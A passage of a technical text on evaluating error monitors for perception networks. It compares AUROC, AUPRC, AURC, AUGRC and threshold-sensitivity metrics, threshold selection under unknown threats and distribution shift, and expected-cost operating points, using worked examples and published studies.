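In a made-up example, a monitor ranks six cases from most to least suspicious as negative, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. AUROC is 0.625 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping the first two cases raises both to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises average precision to only 0.58.

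McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. They also reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. The choice of metric should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If false alarms are worse than misses, high-scoring mistakes should count more, and AUPRC may be suitable. If misses are worse, the metric should favour correcting positives with low scores, however rare positives are.

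AUPRC also depends on the base rate in the test set, so changing the base rate can reverse a ranking. If half of the test cases are positive, made-up monitor A has an AUPRC of 0.850 and made-up monitor B has 0.865. If one case in 1,000 is positive, A has about 0.035 and B has about 0.008. An evaluator who adds positives to make testing easier could therefore choose B for a system where A would be much better.

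The cars tested by Stocco and colleagues show the same dependence. The variational autoencoder had a higher AUROC on the driving network Chauffeur than on another network, Epoch (0.951 versus 0.904), but a lower AUPRC (0.242 versus 0.391). Chauffeur crashed less often, so only about 1.4% of its windows were positive, compared with about 5.3% for Epoch.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports average precision separately for each base rate. An evaluator can also recalculate precision at each threshold for the base rate expected in operation, if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same there.

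Tuning for a single AUPRC across mixed conditions can also favor the conditions with more positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to increase overall AUPRC. The group with more positives benefited most, and in the more realistic version of the experiment, AUROC for the other group fell. For a perception monitor, the groups could be rainy and clear frames. Tuning the monitor for AUPRC might improve it in rain, where violations are common, and make it worse in clear weather, where the vehicle may spend most of its time.

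## Scoring the monitor together with its threshold and its perception model

AUROC and the detection rate both measure how well a monitor separates a perception model's errors from its correct outputs, but neither accounts for how many errors the model makes. Researchers disagree about whether a metric should. Jaeger and colleagues think it should, because a classifier and its monitor share the purpose of preventing unnoticed errors, whether by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. The argument for scoring only the separation is that engineers often add a monitor to an existing network, whose accuracy is the same whichever monitor they choose.

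Comparing monitors by AUROC can mislead when their networks differ, because the monitor with the higher AUROC may belong to the network that makes more errors. In a made-up example, two networks process the same ten frames, and each has its own monitor. Network P is wrong on four frames, which have the four highest suspicion scores, so its monitor has an AUROC of 1.00. Network Q is wrong on only one frame, which has the third-highest score. That frame outscores seven of the nine correct ones, so its monitor has an AUROC of 0.78.

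| Frames accepted | Errors accepted from P | Errors accepted from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

Q lets through fewer errors than P when the system accepts at least seven frames, and it never lets through more. An evaluator who compared only AUROC would choose P, the worse system.

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this with ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate how likely a classifier is to be right. Its developers had reported that it achieved a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, a simpler method that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout's averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On a metric that counts both classifier accuracy and the quality of the confidence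 estimates, dropout was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CIFAR-100.

### Coverage and selective risk

That metric comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. If the system in the example accepts eight frames, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 25% with P and 12.5% with Q.

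The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it is called AURC. To calculate it for N outputs, sort them from least to most suspicious and let R_k be the share of errors among the first k. Then

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

Lower values are better. P has an AURC of 0.113 and Q has 0.034.

AURC also works for errors that vary in size, because R_k can be the average error of the first k outputs. For a camera that estimates distance, AURC is then in metres, and nobody has to decide how large an error counts as wrong. In the six frames used earlier to compare two error bounds, the errors ran from 0.2 to 2.4 metres, and monitor A had the higher AUROC with a bound of 0.5 metres but the lower one with a bound of 1.5 metres. On the same frames, A has an AURC of 0.75 metres and monitor B has 0.60. Random scores would average 1.03, the mean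 error of all six frames, and a perfect ranking would give 0.55. B is better by this measure because A gives the two largest errors lower scores than two moderate ones.

If a contract sets an error bound, an evaluator can count only the part of each error that exceeds it. With a bound of 0.5 metres, B still leads by 0.23 to 0.39, although A separates positives from negatives perfectly at that bound. Unlike AURC, the binary label treats an excess of 0.2 metres and one of 1.9 metres as equally bad.

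Zenk and colleagues give another reason to use a metric that accounts for the size of the errors. Suppose four segmentations have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, and a monitor ranks them perfectly. Swapping the first two lowers the rank correlation between scores and errors by the same amount as swapping the last two. But AURC rises by 0.1 after the first swap, which ranks a poor segmentation as the most trustworthy, and by less than 0.002 after the second, which confuses two that are almost equally bad.

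### Why a few confident errors can dominate AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very low suspicion scores. Paul Jäger, who led the earlier study that recommended AURC, is a co-author.

The problem comes from the division by k. If the least suspicious output of all is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one output, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. An error at rank t, counting from the least suspicious output, adds

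(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the equivalent for a very large test set, in which the weight of an error is −ln q, where q is the share of outputs with lower suspicion scores. This weight grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. At a single threshold, this equals the residual hazard from a confusion matrix. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the residual hazard averaged over all levels of coverage. The table shows how much one error adds to each metric in a test set of 1,000 outputs, with the values multiplied by 1,000.

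| Rank of the error (1 = least suspicious) | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A monitor that accepts 95% of frames would miss both the error at rank 1 and the error at rank 500. AURC weights the first error about 11 times as heavily as the second, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily, so AUGRC is closer to what the operator would experience.

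Because of these weights, AURC can improve when a system gets worse. Traub and colleagues constructed a case with 20 predictions in which AURC improved although accuracy and AUROC both fell. They found a similar case on CIFAR-10 when they compared DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with an option to abstain, with the entropy of predictions averaged by Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking but worse AURC, mostly because of a few confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore be very sensitive to annotation mistakes, since a confident correct answer on a mislabelled image is scored as a confident error.

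They then ranked 13 scoring methods with both metrics on six datasets, using 500 resampled versions of each test set. The top three methods differed between the metrics on five of the six datasets. Some of the largest differences arose because the researchers tuned each method separately for each metric. On BREEDS, a set of photographs in 13 broad classes, one version of DeepGamblers ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC with separate tuning, but first by AURC and second by AUGRC when both rankings used the same settings. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC whether or not the settings were the same. Some other changes in rank were between methods with nearly equal results.

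AUGRC has not fully replaced AURC, and *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both. Both metrics, like AUROC, average over settings that no operator would use. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some of these settings are irrelevant. For a camera that must accept nearly everything, an evaluator could average the residual hazard over coverage from 95% to 100%.

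### One network or several

For errors that are simply right or wrong, Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy, a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The first term is the hazard due to imperfect ranking, and the second is the hazard that would remain with a perfect ranking. For the ten frames, the total hazard is 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 for network P and 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025 for network Q.

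This formula resolves much of the dispute. If every monitor watches the same network, a is constant and AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so the two metrics rank the monitors identically. An evaluator choosing a monitor for a finished network can use either one. If the acceptable false-alarm rate is known, the evaluator can instead use the detection rate at that rate. AURC can still rank the monitors differently because it depends on where in the order the errors fall.

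If the networks differ, AUROC alone is the wrong basis for choosing a system. For a network that is 95% accurate, raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers AUGRC from 0.0108 to 0.0060. Keeping AUROC at 0.80 and raising accuracy to 97% lowers AUGRC to 0.0063, which is nearly as good. Engineers who could make only one of these improvements could not compare them using AUROC alone.

A combined score can also be good when the monitor is weak, because the network is accurate. When Jaeger and colleagues used softmax probability as the suspicion score on CIFAR-10, AURC improved from 0.0056 with a convolutional network to 0.00095 with a vision transformer. AUROC was almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.949. Nearly all the improvement in AURC came from accuracy, which rose from 94.4% to 98.8%. Researchers whose monitor requires changes to the network should therefore report accuracy and AUROC as well as the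 combined score.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

All of these areas cover every threshold, but a deployed monitor runs at only one. Dang and colleagues tested how well engineers can choose that threshold without knowing what will go wrong. They built 24 monitors by applying four scoring methods to two networks on each of three image datasets. They then tested each monitor against nine threats: three sources of unseen classes, three kinds of altered image and three adversarial attacks. They used error labels throughout.

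For each threat, they set the threshold with four different collections of data:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat itself
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They always tested the result on separate ordinary images and separate examples of the threat.

They first chose thresholds by F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a monitor that rejected everything. F1 rewards frequent alarms when positives are common, so they then tried balancing the positives and negatives before calculating F1, and also tried the g-mean, which is

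g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that always raises an alarm has a g-mean of zero. Monitors caught more errors but also raised more false alarms when their thresholds were chosen by balanced F1 rather than by g-mean.

Thresholds worked best when engineers had examples of the threat itself. Examples of other threats did not make up for not having them. Without them, the best approach was to use ordinary images alone and choose the threshold by g-mean. When the data included the eight other threats, adding the real one made no significant difference, probably because it was diluted among the rest. Dang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect the same performance against an unforeseen threat, and that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they assumed the threat was known.

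They explain this with one monitor that had to detect the effects of an adversarial attack. The other threats included changes that barely affected the network and others that made it fail without looking unusual. Mixing these threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, so the threshold chosen by balanced F1 was too low for the actual attack and the one chosen by g-mean was too high.

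These comparisons use average ranks and significance tests, so they do not show how large the differences are. The g-mean is also a poor fit for some systems. A detection rate of 90% with 20% false alarms gives a g-mean of 0.85, while 60% with 1% gives 0.77. The first setting would be unusable with a camera that takes ten frames a second, because it would raise about two false alarms every second. The study found that thresholds tuned by g-mean beat the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs, but it compared them on F1 and g-mean itself, and the usual rule raised fewer false alarms.

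### How much room the threshold has

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric for how sensitive a monitor is to the choice of threshold. Two monitors can both have an AUROC of 100%, yet one may have a wide gap between its scores for familiar and novel images while the other has almost none. A small mistake in setting the threshold would do little harm with the wide gap but a lot with the narrow one.

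Their metric is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For suspicion scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the share of positives missed against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the negatives, and the area under the other equals 1 minus the average score of the positives. This gives a simpler form:

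AUTC = ½ × (1 − average positive score + average negative score)

The best possible AUTC is 0, and random scores give 0.5. Two of the paper's hypothetical monitors with perfect AUROC had AUTCs of 0.05 and 0.43.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues name several limits of AUTC. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although one may be more harmful than the other. It favours scores near 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score is meant to be a probability. It also changes when someone rescales the scores. For example, if every negative scores 0.4 and every positive 0.6, AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scale so that they score 0.1 and 0.9 lowers AUTC to 0.1, but the monitor can still raise exactly the same alarms. This last limit is serious when comparing monitors, because their scores often have different natural scales.

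Their test of two real monitors, ODIN and SNGP, shows both the problem and the metric's weakness. They set each monitor's threshold in two ways and applied each threshold unchanged to three sets of novel images. One threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, and the other gave equal miss and false-alarm rates on a separate novel set, CIFAR-100.

| Threshold and monitor | False alarms | Missed: TinyImageNet | Missed: LSUN | Missed: SVHN |
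|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of familiar images accepted: ODIN | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| 95% of familiar images accepted: SNGP | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Equal rates on CIFAR-100: ODIN | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| Equal rates on CIFAR-100: SNGP | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

For each monitor, the share of novel images missed changed most with the threshold on the test set where its AUTC was worst. But AUTC was a poor guide to which monitor was better. On TinyImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), yet it missed more than three times as many novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. Its miss rate also changed more when the threshold moved. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting a fixed threshold alongside AUTC and using that threshold for every test set. The table supports doing both even when AUTC is not reported.

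A metric can instead use a new threshold at every point. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) scores systems that use two suspicion scores, each with its own threshold. At each level of coverage, its version of AURC uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk on the test data. Two scores can therefore never look worse than one, and the result is an upper limit on performance that an operator might not reach.

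### When the false-alarm rate changes in operation

Suppose the suspicion scores of good frames follow a normal distribution, and engineers set the threshold so that 1% of good frames raise an alarm. If conditions change and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 3.4%, and if it rises by a full standard deviation, 9.2%. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the rates would be 13% and 26%, so the relative increase is larger for the stricter threshold. AUROC would not change if the scores of bad frames rose by the same amount.

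The change can be much larger. In the runway study, strong fog raised the input-based monitor's false-alarm rate from 19% to 94%.

Engineers can attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold, but it covers only data like the data they used to set it. Gogulapati (2026) tested such a guarantee in *ShiftGuard*, using a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93% accurate. The threshold had to accept as many images as possible while guaranteeing that no more than 5% of accepted outputs would be wrong. With a threshold set on 1,000 labelled images, the entropy score met the target. It accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.1% of the accepted images.

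With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any threshold. The study had 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and the guarantee had to hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. Under that requirement, a threshold must accept at least 171 labelled images without error to prove that it meets the 5% limit. The experiment used one network and one dataset, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over to others. The 171-image minimum still applies to other networks and datasets if the number of combinations, confidence level and error limit are the same.

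The guarantee assumes that images in operation come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for a 15% error limit on CIFAR-100 with a similar method. The limit held closely on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones, where a monitor is most needed.

Operators can detect some of these changes without labels. If bad frames are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is close to the false-alarm rate. A sudden rise in the overall rate means either that the threshold no longer suits the conditions or that the perception model is failing more often. An operator would have to label a sample of the alarms to find out which.

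### Choosing an operating point by expected cost

F1 and g-mean contain a fixed judgement about how misses compare with false alarms. An operator can state that judgement directly as costs. If π is the base rate, the expected cost per frame is

π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

This score is a weighted sum of the residual hazard and the lost availability from the confusion matrix. It leaves out the disruption from correct alarms, which is small when positives are rare.

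In a made-up example, one frame in 1,000 violates a contract, so 100,000 frames contain 100 violations. A false alarm has a penalty of 1 unit. The table shows the total penalty at three settings of one monitor, for each of three possible penalties for a miss.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Total if a miss costs 20 | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
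| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Strict | 40% | 0.1% | **1,300** | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Medium | 70% | 1% | 1,599 | **3,999** | 30,999 |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 5,195 | 5,995 | **14,995** |

With a penalty of 100 per miss, the medium setting is best. It misses 30 violations, for a penalty of 3,000, and raises 999 false alarms. The loose setting would avoid 20 of those misses and reduce their penalty by 2,000, but it would add 3,996 false alarms.

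The operator needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the medium setting is the best of the three whenever a miss is between about 30 and 200 times as bad. The base rate matters just as much as this ratio. If one frame in 100 violated the contract and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose setting would be best, as it is in the last column.

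The cost of a miss should be the average harm that an alarm would prevent, which may be much less than the cost of an accident. Many contract violations are harmless, as in the simulated landings, and the fallback may also fail. If it prevents the harm from only half of the violations that the monitor detects, the total at a cost of 100 is 8,100 for the strict setting, 7,499 for the medium one and 10,495 for the loose one. The loose setting is then worse than having no monitor.

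Expected cost also accounts for the perception model, because a better model has a lower base rate of violations. Suppose a second network violates the contract half as often, in 50 of the 100,000 frames, but its monitor detects only 50% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate. If each miss costs 100 and the fallback always works, the total cost is about 3,500. The first network at the medium setting costs 3,999, even though its monitor detects 70% of violations at the same false-alarm rate.
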